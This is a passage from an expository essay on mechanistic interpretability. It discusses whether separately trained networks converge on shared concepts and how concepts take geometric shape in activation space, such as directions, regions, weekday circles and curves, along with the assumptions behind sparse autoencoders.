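If the world determines which concepts are good, separately trained systems should learn concepts that we can translate into one another. The theorems on natural latents and condensation predict this for learners that meet the theorems' conditions, but real networks may not meet them. Researchers have therefore compared trained networks directly.

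### Similar distances and the same units

The claim that different networks form the same concepts has a weak form, that they place the same items at similar distances from one another, and a strong form, that each feature of one network has a counterpart in the other.

Suppose two networks each represent three objects, using two numbers per object. In network A, the first number is 1 if the object is red and the second is 1 if it is round.

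| Object | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Fire engine | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| White football | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

In both networks, the tomato is 1 away from both the fire engine and the football, which are 1.41 apart. The weak form therefore holds exactly. But neither of B's numbers tracks redness as A's first number does. B's first number is the same for the fire engine and the football, and its second differs between the tomato and the fire engine, although both are red.

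B's activations are A's rotated by 45 degrees, so B still has a direction for red. The dot product with (0.71, −0.71) is 1 for the tomato and the fire engine and 0 for the football. Whether the two networks share a concept of red depends on whether we ignore rotations. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), methods for aligning representations usually ignore them, whereas dictionary methods assume sparse features, which restricts the changes they can ignore. SAEs are an obvious way to test the strong form, but two SAEs trained on the same network often learn different features, so a mismatch between networks may come from the SAEs.

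If we ignore too many differences between learners, agreement becomes trivial. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) recalls a result about similarity measures that ignore every invertible linear change to the activations. Such a measure can't distinguish any two networks if each activation has at least as many numbers as there are inputs and no input's activation is a weighted sum of the others. This is Newman's problem again, since a sufficiently free choice of translation will match anything to anything.

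### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and captions are like the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, networks trained on either will come to represent the reality behind both.

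To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave one of them pictures from Wikipedia and the other the captions. For each item i, they found its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and calculated the share that the models had in common:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

For example, with k = 2, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a robin might be pictures of a sparrow and a nest. If the nearest neighbours of its caption are the captions for the sparrow and a Christmas card, this item scores one half.

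Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks were more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

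They also prove that convergence would occur in an idealised world. They consider a learner that has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs chosen at random. Its best strategy is to make the dot product of two activations equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Suppose a beach appears near the sea four times as often as chance predicts. The logarithm of this ratio is log 4, about 1.39. If every event produces exactly one picture and one word, the words "beach" and "sea" occur together in the same proportion as the pictures do, so a learner trained on the words and one trained on the pictures arrive at the same similarities.

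The proof fails if several events share a description. Suppose beaches and cliffs are equally common, but beaches appear near the sea four times as often as chance would predict and cliffs twice as often. If people use the word "shore" for both, "shore" occurs near "sea" three times as often as chance would predict. The language learner then has one similarity, log 3, while the vision learner has two, log 4 for beaches and log 2 for cliffs.

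Huh and colleagues acknowledged that a caption can't convey everything about watching an eclipse, and that a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech. They found that more detailed captions made language models more similar to vision models, as one would expect if missing information explained part of the difference. They also noted that robotics had not shown the same convergence, that systems built for narrow tasks might never converge, and that researchers' preference for human-like systems could produce some convergence by itself.

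"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" has one main caveat, which is that the measured effect is small. The score between vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbour among the 1,024 pairs used, so the models clearly agree to some extent, but the hypothesis predicts much more agreement in the long run.

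### Better baselines

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is an alternative to neighbour overlap that compares two models' full tables of similarities between items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on CKA even if their representations are unrelated. When each activation contains many more numbers than there are inputs, random activations are nearly perpendicular to one another. Both tables then look alike because they have large values where an item is compared with itself and small values elsewhere. The custom of reporting the best-matching pair of layers also favours deeper models. Two models with 30 and 40 layers have 1,200 possible pairs, so the best score can be high by luck.

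To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recorded the best score each time. If s is the real score and c is a threshold that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if negative. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near one another, but not on the distances, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

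*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. For example, placing three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line gives them the same nearest neighbours as placing them at 0, 1 and 30.

They therefore looked for a global measure that also ignores exact distances, and chose the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the overlap between trees also rose with capability. When they gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed more, the scores fell and the trend weakened. Some of the fall was inevitable, since at one of their stricter settings a 10 per cent difference in length removes nearly all the credit for a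 link. The weaker trend is better evidence than the lower scores that distances converge less than neighbours do.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both results. The minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links the models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeated the local one. They also argue that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove a trend by itself, because the chance level rises with the effective dimension of the activations. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language models or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems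 right given how much the results depend on the choice of layer.

Shuffling also doesn't remove every kind of uninteresting similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.61 between trained models but 0.86 between untrained ones. Much of the similarity presumably comes from the input and the architecture rather than training, as with SAEs trained on random networks. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same concepts from training. The input and architecture are less likely to explain similarity between a vision model and a language model, since one receives pixels and the other words.

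### Larger samples

In a set of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A picture of a car and its caption may both have other vehicles as neighbours because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested one vision model and one language model with up to 15 million items. The overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large collection, the two models may give the same item different but sensible neighbours. The vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

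Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the fixed number of neighbours, since ten items out of millions cover a much smaller region than ten out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues' results largely support this explanation, since the overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the collection. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, remained much more similar under the same test. The fall therefore seems to reflect both a stricter test and a real difference in how vision and language models represent fine distinctions.

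Better captions reduced the disagreement between vision and language models but did not remove it. Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for each picture, and the improvement stalled after 100 to 250 words. They also compared how the models ranked all the distances between pictures, and found that vision and language models agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as much as vision models agreed with each other. The trend that Huh and colleagues had found did not continue in recent language models on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where the old trend line predicted similarity to a vision model less accurately than guessing the average. It partly continued on measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

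This suggests that vision and language models form similar broad categories, such as cars and birds, but differ more in how they arrange the members of each. The similarity is notable given how different their training data are, but translating one model's concepts into the other's would lose many of the finer distinctions.

### Shared data or a shared world

Networks could also resemble one another because they learned from the same data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested this by varying how much training data two models shared while keeping the amount of data, the task and the architecture fixed. More overlap in data generally produced higher CKA, as did more overlap between tasks.

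Overlapping training data is a serious difficulty for comparisons between large language models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that most of the language models it studied drew on overlapping sources such as Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books. It argues that shared data can't be the whole explanation for the similarity between models, because vision and language models are also similar, but accepts that nobody has fully separated the effects of shared data from those of a shared reality. Even pictures and text have a common source, because people photograph and write about the same things. If people often photograph and write about dogs on beaches, both kinds of model will associate dogs with beaches more strongly than is justified by how often dogs are actually there.

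There is also evidence that networks can behave alike without representing things alike. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, presented in different orders. In one experiment, both orders led to about 98.7 per cent accuracy, but the networks' representations differed. In the main experiment, the average difference on the paper's measure was 0.153 after 10,000 updates. It averaged 0.190 in five longer runs of 50,000 updates, so further training did not remove it. Huh and colleagues could reply that they predict convergence for large models with many tasks, not for small ones that only classify digits. But the result shows that matching behaviour is not enough to infer matching concepts.

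Even perfect agreement between two networks would not settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the hypothesis with the problem of the horse and the night cow, since two detectors can agree completely and both mistake a cow at night for a horse. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the probability distribution over events in Huh and colleagues' idealised world is not itself a representation, so representations can't literally converge on it. A defender can reasonably reply that representations converge on an accurate model of that distribution, but a shared model of the photographs people take is different from a shared model of the world.

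### Learned and learnable concepts

Two systems that form different concepts might still be able to learn each other's. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the universality of learned concepts, which holds if different systems arrive at the same concepts, from the universality of learnable concepts, which holds if any sufficiently capable system could acquire the concepts of any other. For example, someone who has never played chess lacks the concept of a pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one, but she can learn it.

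If learned concepts were universal, people would already have the concepts that networks use, and interpretability would mostly consist of finding the right label for each feature. If only learnable concepts were universal, some features would have no adequate label yet, and researchers would have to learn new concepts to understand those features. If neither were universal, people might never understand parts of some networks, no matter how good their tools became.

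Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the success of interpretability depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. The principle requires only that people can learn the relevant concepts, not that they already have them. They also argue that the best explanation for someone depends on the concepts that person starts with. A researcher who describes every feature in familiar words may therefore miss what is unfamiliar about it.

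However, "learnable" can mean several things. A person could do every multiplication in a small network by hand without understanding why the network works. A concept that took a lifetime to learn would be learnable in principle but useless to a researcher with a month to check a model. The optimistic conjecture is useful only if people can learn the concepts in a reasonable time and then apply them to new cases.

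### Concepts that people lack

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. A useful new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the lists of numbers that represent them. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

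These examples show that people can use a new word to influence a model's behaviour. But people already have the concepts of length and variety, so the model mostly learned what people meant. Learning an unfamiliar concept from a machine is harder, because a person could use a word to get the right result without knowing what concept it represents in the model.

The best test so far comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior alternatives. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it passed two checks. An earlier version of AlphaZero had to improve after training on positions that illustrated the concept, which showed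 that the concept was teachable. The direction also had to be easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games, which suggested that the concept was new to people.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much they improved by learning the concepts rather than by practicing with unusual positions. The players could also have picked up several smaller ideas that led to the same moves. Still, the result is some evidence that there are concepts people can learn but had not already learned.

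The AlphaZero case is also a problem for definitions that require a concept to be human-interpretable. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat the hidden variables behind a text as human-interpretable concepts. If "interpretable" means that people already understand the concept, AlphaZero lacked it until the grandmasters learned it, even though AlphaZero itself didn't change. If it means that people could come to understand the concept, AlphaZero had it all along, but whether a network has a concept still depends on what people are able to learn, so a chess program would have fewer concepts if people had worse memories.

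It is better to require interpretability for us to know a concept, not for the network to have it. Barez and colleagues' definition allows this, since a reusable unit of information need not have a name. But dropping the requirement makes mistakes harder to catch. If a researcher claims to have found the concept of a pin, other people can check her examples against what they know about chess. They can't check a concept that no person has in this way, so she needs other evidence, such as successfully predicting how the program will play in positions she has not yet examined.

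## The shape of a concept in activation space

A concept in activation space might be a direction, a region, a curve or a surface. Its shape affects whether a network can represent how strongly each instance belongs to the concept (degree), which instances are alike (similarity), and which come before or between others (order). Schut and colleagues looked only for directions when they searched AlphaZero for new concepts, so they would probably have missed a concept with any other shape.

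### Directions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) identifies two claims in the *linear representation hypothesis*. The first is that each concept lies along a single line. The second is that an activation is a sum of a few concepts in varying amounts, which is also an assumption behind SAEs.

On this account, the degree to which a concept is present is the amount of its direction in the activation. A larger amount of a "temperature" direction is easy to interpret, but a larger amount of a "Tuesday" direction is less so. It could mean that the passage is more clearly about Tuesday, or that Tuesday matters more in it. The angle between two concepts' directions measures their similarity. Concepts can be ordered only along a single line, where cold, warm and hot can have the values 1, 2 and 3. If the seven days have seven perpendicular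 directions, every pair of days is equally far apart, so Wednesday is no closer to Tuesday than Saturday is.

There is good evidence that networks represent some concepts as directions in activation space, such as the discs in Othello-GPT. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the much broader claim that every direction a network uses stands for one concept, which people can understand in isolation, and that a long enough list of these concepts would fully describe what the network computes. Showing that a network is safe by listing its features and checking each one would require something close to this hypothesis to be true.

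Some directions in activation space probably don't represent concepts. A direction can have a clear function in the network without representing anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times has to count the repetitions, but the count need not correspond to anything in its input or output. If a network had a counter like this, someone who studied the texts that activate it might see no pattern.

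A network can also follow a rule without having a direction for it. In a chess program, many small calculations might each rule out some moves and together prevent every illegal knight move, though none of them encodes the rule for how knights move. Some behaviour must work this way, because a program that had to look up every rule before following it would also need a rule for looking up rules, and so on.

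A defender can answer the first objection by allowing features whose meaning is their role in a computation. Directions would still be the basic units, but people could no longer expect to understand each one by itself. A structure that contributes to the network's computation but doesn't break down into separate directions would be a problem even for this weaker position.

### Regions

A direction and a threshold define the region on one side of a flat boundary. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties are convex regions in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If red is convex, every shade between two red shades is also red. One way to get convex regions is to choose a typical example of each concept and assign every point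 to the nearest example, an approach close to prototype theory.

If a concept is a region of activation space, an example fits the concept better the closer it lies to the typical example, and two examples are more similar the closer they lie to each other. The order of concepts depends on how their regions are arranged in the space. Orange is between red and yellow because its region lies between theirs, and the orange region alone doesn't contain this information.

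Zhang and colleagues, who define a concept as a set of data points, distinguish three ways a group of SAE entries can match one. The group counts as active only where all its members are. It *detects* the concept if it is active on all of the concept's points, so an entry that is always active detects every concept. It *separates* the concept if it is also inactive on all the other data. It *approximates* the concept if the region where it is active also matches the concept's region, to within a small error, in parts of the space where there are no data. This last condition matters because a group that separates the existing data may still be active in large empty areas where a new input could fall.

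In a standard SAE, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a group of entries is active together on a convex region. A concept's *convex hull* is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. In a finite dataset, one entry can separate a concept from the remaining data if and only if their convex hulls don't overlap. A group can do so if and only if the concept's hull contains none of the remaining data.

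Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a circle. One straight boundary cuts off Saturday and Sunday, so a single entry can separate the weekend. A single entry can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because the triangle they form overlaps with the shape formed by the other four days. Three entries are enough, because no other day is inside the triangle. One entry excludes Tuesday, another excludes Thursday and the third excludes the weekend.

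Suppose the centre of the circle stands for an unspecified day. Any convex region that contains all seven days also contains the centre, so no convex region in this plane can include every particular day and exclude the unspecified one, however many entries are used. A third dimension might make this possible.

Approximation is more demanding, because a group can approximate a concept as closely as we like only if the concept is convex, apart from negligible differences. For smooth, rounded regions in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that the error with m entries can shrink at a rate of m^(−2/(r−1)). In two dimensions, doubling the number of entries cuts this bound to a quarter. In 11 dimensions, halving it takes 32 times as many entries. These results concern which concepts an SAE could represent with suitable entries, but training may not find those entries.

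### The weekday circle

Days of the week have a cyclic order, which a single line can't represent. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature *reducible* if rotating its axes can split it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way, and breeds of dog in the second. A circle splits in neither way, because its two coordinates depend on each other however we rotate the axes.

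Researchers grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) entries with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. Their groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months.

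A circle makes some calculations easy. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, we can place day k at

(cos(51.4° × k), sin(51.4° × k)),

since 51.4° is a seventh of a full turn. Moving forward two days is then a rotation by 102.9°, which takes the point (x, y) to

(−0.223x − 0.975y, 0.975x − 0.223y).

Saturday is at (−0.223, −0.975). The first coordinate becomes 0.05 + 0.95 = 1 and the second becomes −0.217 + 0.217 = 0, which gives (1, 0), the position of Monday. The same formula works for every day, with no special rule for the end of the week.

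If each day of the week is a single number x along one direction, no formula of the form ax + b can turn every day into the day two days later. Applying the formula seven times would move each day forward 14 days, which brings it back to where it started. This multiplies x by a⁷, so a⁷ must be 1, and therefore a is 1. Each application then just adds b, and adding b seven times must change nothing, so b is 0. The formula therefore leaves every day where it was, giving Saturday instead of Monday as the day two days after Saturday.

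A network could still use a single direction if it added a non-linear step. With Monday as 1 and Sunday as 7, it could find the day two days after Saturday by adding 2 to 6 and then subtracting 7 because the total is more than 7. It could also use seven directions, one for each day, and a table that sends Saturday to Monday, Sunday to Tuesday and so on, but it would have to learn each row of the table separately.

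Distances between days on the circle are also a sensible measure of similarity. If the radius is 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two apart in the week are separated by 1.56, and days three apart by 1.95. Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. The order has no first or last day, and distance from the centre could represent degree.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven intervals. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got 8, about as many as guessing would get, even though it has the circle too.

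They then moved the starting day's activation to another day's position on a fitted circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying the whole activation from a prompt that started from that other day. The position on the circle was therefore enough to determine which day the calculation started from.

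### Does the model rotate the circle?

These models may answer by rotation, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a close relative, Llama-3.1-8B, adds ordinary numbers and then converts the total into a day or month. To find six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

The model combines the starting month and the interval in its 18th layer, at the last token of the question. Feucht and colleagues found a circle at the word for the month, but they did not reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the month and the interval.

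They also copied part of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, this copying gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. Copying from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected total, or that total plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. Totals of 3 and 15 stayed distinct, although both correspond to March. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for 20 months after October, the copied activation often produced the correct total. In those cases, the mistake came from converting the total into a month.

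When adding, the model represents the total by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among others, much as the last digit of 14 gives its position in a cycle of ten. These periods don't match the calendar's cycles of weekdays and months. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that layer's multi-layer perceptron, perform the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

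The earlier intervention could have the same result in a model that doesn't calculate by rotation. The model could use the circle to identify Saturday, convert it to 6, add 2, and convert 8 to Monday. Moving the starting point around the circle would still change the answer. The shape of a representation limits which calculations are easy, but we can't infer from it which one the network performs.

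### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

If a model's activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, the points between Tuesday and Wednesday might represent late Tuesday, or uncertainty between the two days. Engels and colleagues found some support for the first idea, since adding "very late" to a day moved its activation towards the next day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested both ideas, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved an activation around it in equal increments. When they did this in the second layer, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, like a staircase. This pattern was much less visible when they intervened in layer 28, close to the output. An earlier study reported smooth changes after intervening that late, so its result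 is weak evidence that the model's representation is continuous.

Time of day had very little to do with position on the ring. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. For sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a separate direction for early and late changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

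When prompts left the day uncertain, as in "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations also stayed close to one of the two days' spokes rather than between them, but moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre. The angle therefore seems to represent the day, and the radius something like the degree of confidence with which the text indicates it.

In ordinary web text, activations for the same day of the week were widely scattered. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days at the end of the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clear clusters. Most of the scatter came from the context, which shifted all seven days together.

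Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the staircase partly reflects the model's tendency to predict the names of days. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate states, since there is no day between Tuesday and Wednesday. The circle could still represent which days are neighbours, even if the points between them don't represent anything.

### Curves for continuous quantities

A concept with intermediate values, such as a car's position on a hill, can be represented along a curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in May 2026, describes a small model trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The model's embeddings for different positions formed a curve. Moving an embedding along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hill in the predicted image. Moving it in a straight line between two positions either garbled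 the image or, where the line crossed another part of the curve, made the car jump to another place.

Position is a single quantity with an obvious order, so a straight direction could have represented it. The experiment shows that a concept can vary along one dimension without being a direction in activation space. Distance has to be measured along the curve, because two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along it.

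Language models also represent quantities along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it must track how many characters are already on the line. It adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total along a curve in a few dimensions. Families of sparse features each cover part of the curve, and the researchers compare these features to place cells in the brain. Attention heads then "twist" the curves to help predict the line break.

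A toy example shows why twisting might help. The number of characters so far and the width of the line are points on the same circle, at 3° per character. Each character in the next word then rotates the first point by another 3°. The dot product of the two points is now largest when the word would exactly fill the line, so a later layer could use this number to determine whether the word fits. A curve used this way would be part of the calculation itself, unlike the weekday circle in Llama.

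### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

SAEs describe activations with straight directions, but they can still reconstruct a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways. In *compact capture*, a small, fixed group of entries reconstructs every point on the curve, in amounts that vary from point to point. In *tiling*, different entries cover different parts of the curve.

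For the weekday circle, compact capture could use two perpendicular entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with an offset of (−1, −1) to keep the amounts from being negative. Monday would have amounts of 2 and 1, and Saturday about 0.78 and 0.03. Neither entry would stand for a day, and the two would be hard to label separately. Tiling could use seven entries, one per day, with no offset. The amounts would add up to 1 for every day, compared with an average of 2 for the compact version, so the standard sparsity penalty is lower for tiling in this example.

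Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other shapes. With very few active entries, the SAEs *shattered* the shapes into pieces that shared almost no entries. With an intermediate number, close to four in their setup, the SAEs came closest to compact capture. With more, they spread each shape across many overlapping entries, and no small group of entries could reconstruct the whole shape. The researchers call this *dilution*.

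They then tested five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B, using only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. They found dilution for concepts such as temperature, colour and historical year. Some entries for years were active for all years with the same last digit, while others covered a particular decade. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one temperature entry is labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another concerns extreme heat. Each label is reasonable, but neither shows that the entries lie at opposite ends of one scale.

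SAEs trained with different random seeds find different entries, perhaps partly because a curve can be divided in many ways that reconstruct it equally well. Two SAEs might then have few entries in common and still describe the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of entries that tend to be active together, or groups in which one entry tends to be active when the others aren't. Comparing the entries' directions worked less well, since entries for neighbouring parts of a curve can point in quite different directions.

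Tiling isn't always a failure, though. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekday ring consists of seven separate states, an SAE with one entry for each day describes those states well and omits only their arrangement.

### The geometry each design assumes

The type of SAE also affects which concepts a researcher can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this from where each design allows an entry to be active. A standard (ReLU) SAE computes a score for each entry and sets negative scores to zero. JumpReLU sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. In both, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, an entry is active only if its score is among the k highest.

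| Design | What it assumes about concepts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | Concepts that need a curved boundary |
| TopK | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions | Concepts that differ only in size, or that need different numbers of dimensions |

Suppose cold, warm and hot lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. A flat boundary that puts warm on the active side also puts cold or hot there, so no single ReLU entry can be active for warm alone. In TopK, if we ignore offsets, scaling up an activation multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the same entries are active for all three temperatures. TopK also uses the same number of entries for every input, which may be too many for a one-dimensional concept and too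 few for a five-dimensional one.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models, and found that SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. They also built an SAE called SpaDE that allows concepts to have curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and report that it found concepts the others had missed. SpaDE also has assumptions, however. If an SAE finds only concepts with flat boundaries, this may be due more to the SAE's design than to how the network represents concepts.

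### Shapes that come from text

Training on text can produce these shapes even if no calculation uses them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the shapes from how often words occur together. They start with simple word embeddings, where the dot product of two words' vectors approximates the score from Huh and colleagues' proof. That score is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

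Suppose the dot product of two seasons' vectors depends only on how far apart the seasons are: 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Each season's average dot product with the four seasons is (3 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1. Centring the vectors on their average subtracts 1 from every dot product, leaving 2, 0 and −2. The centred vectors therefore have the same length, with neighbouring seasons at right angles and opposite seasons pointing in opposite directions. These dot products alone are enough to place the seasons on a circle in the order of the year.

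Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the words are evenly spaced around a cycle and their scores depend only on their separation, their vectors consist of sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves usually have the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the two main dimensions shows a circle. By the same reasoning, a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, forms an open curve with ripples. Places form something like a curved sheet, from which a linear probe can recover coordinates. The predicted shapes closely match those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

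The months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers removed all the scores between pairs of months from the Wikipedia data, although they left May out of the plot. This suggests that the circle doesn't exist only because people mention neighbouring months together.

Other words explain why. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse. In the researchers' model, the time of year t is a latent variable that affects how likely each word is:

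P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)).

Here tᵢ is the time of year most strongly associated with word i, and g is largest when t = tᵢ. If the words are independent given t, averaging over the year makes the score for two words depend only on how far apart their times of year are. Because so many words carry this seasonal information, removing the 144 scores among the 12 months from a 25,000-by-25,000 table of words makes little difference. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

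A shape with this origin can still be a map of the world. Unlike the ink stain that happened to match London, the circle of months depends on what it depicts, because each month's weather and holidays affect what people write. If it snowed in August in the places people write about, "ski" would tend to occur with "August" instead.

The map would reflect the biases of the people who wrote the text, though. If most of the text comes from the northern hemisphere, "ski" will be near December, which is right for Norway but wrong for Chile. The months would still be in the right order, so part of the map can be accurate everywhere while another part reflects where the writers live. The week is a human convention that isn't based on the seasons, so the territory of the weekday circle is largely what people say and do on different days.

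Knowing how the shape arose doesn't tell us whether the network uses it as a map. Simple word embeddings contain the circle of months but do no calendar calculations, and GPT-2 has the circle of weekdays but can't work out which day comes two days after Saturday. A researcher who plots either circle can read the order of the months or days from it, but there is no evidence that anything in these models does.

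## Combining concepts and reasoning with them

Many philosophers would say that GPT-2 lacks the concept of Saturday because, although it represents the weekdays in a circle, it can't count forward from one day to another. On their view, part of having a concept is being able to combine it with others and draw conclusions from the result. If they are right, defining a concept by how well it predicts some data leaves out something essential, since a model can explain nearly all the variance in the data without being able to combine concepts or reason with them.

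### Why thoughts come in families

In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that pass activity to one another along weighted connections. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism might describe how the brain implements thinking, but not thinking itself.

1. Some abilities to think come together. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this *systematicity*.
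2. If each thought were a single symbol without parts, this would be a coincidence. Someone can memorise one line of a phrase book without knowing the next, just as she can learn the word "rabbit" without learning "tree".
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts, arranged according to the same rule, it is no coincidence. Anyone who has the parts and the rule can form both thoughts.
4. So thoughts have parts that recur in other thoughts.
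5. The states of a connectionist network have no such parts. A connection from one unit to another means only that the first sends activity to the second, not that the first is a component of the second.
6. So the mind, considered as something that represents the world, is not a connectionist network.

The fourth step matters most for defining a concept, and it doesn't depend on the last two. It implies that the concept of John contributes the same thing to "John loves the girl" as to "the girl loves John". A direction that is active in passages about John might be a part that makes this same contribution to both sentences, or it might only indicate that somebody has mentioned him.

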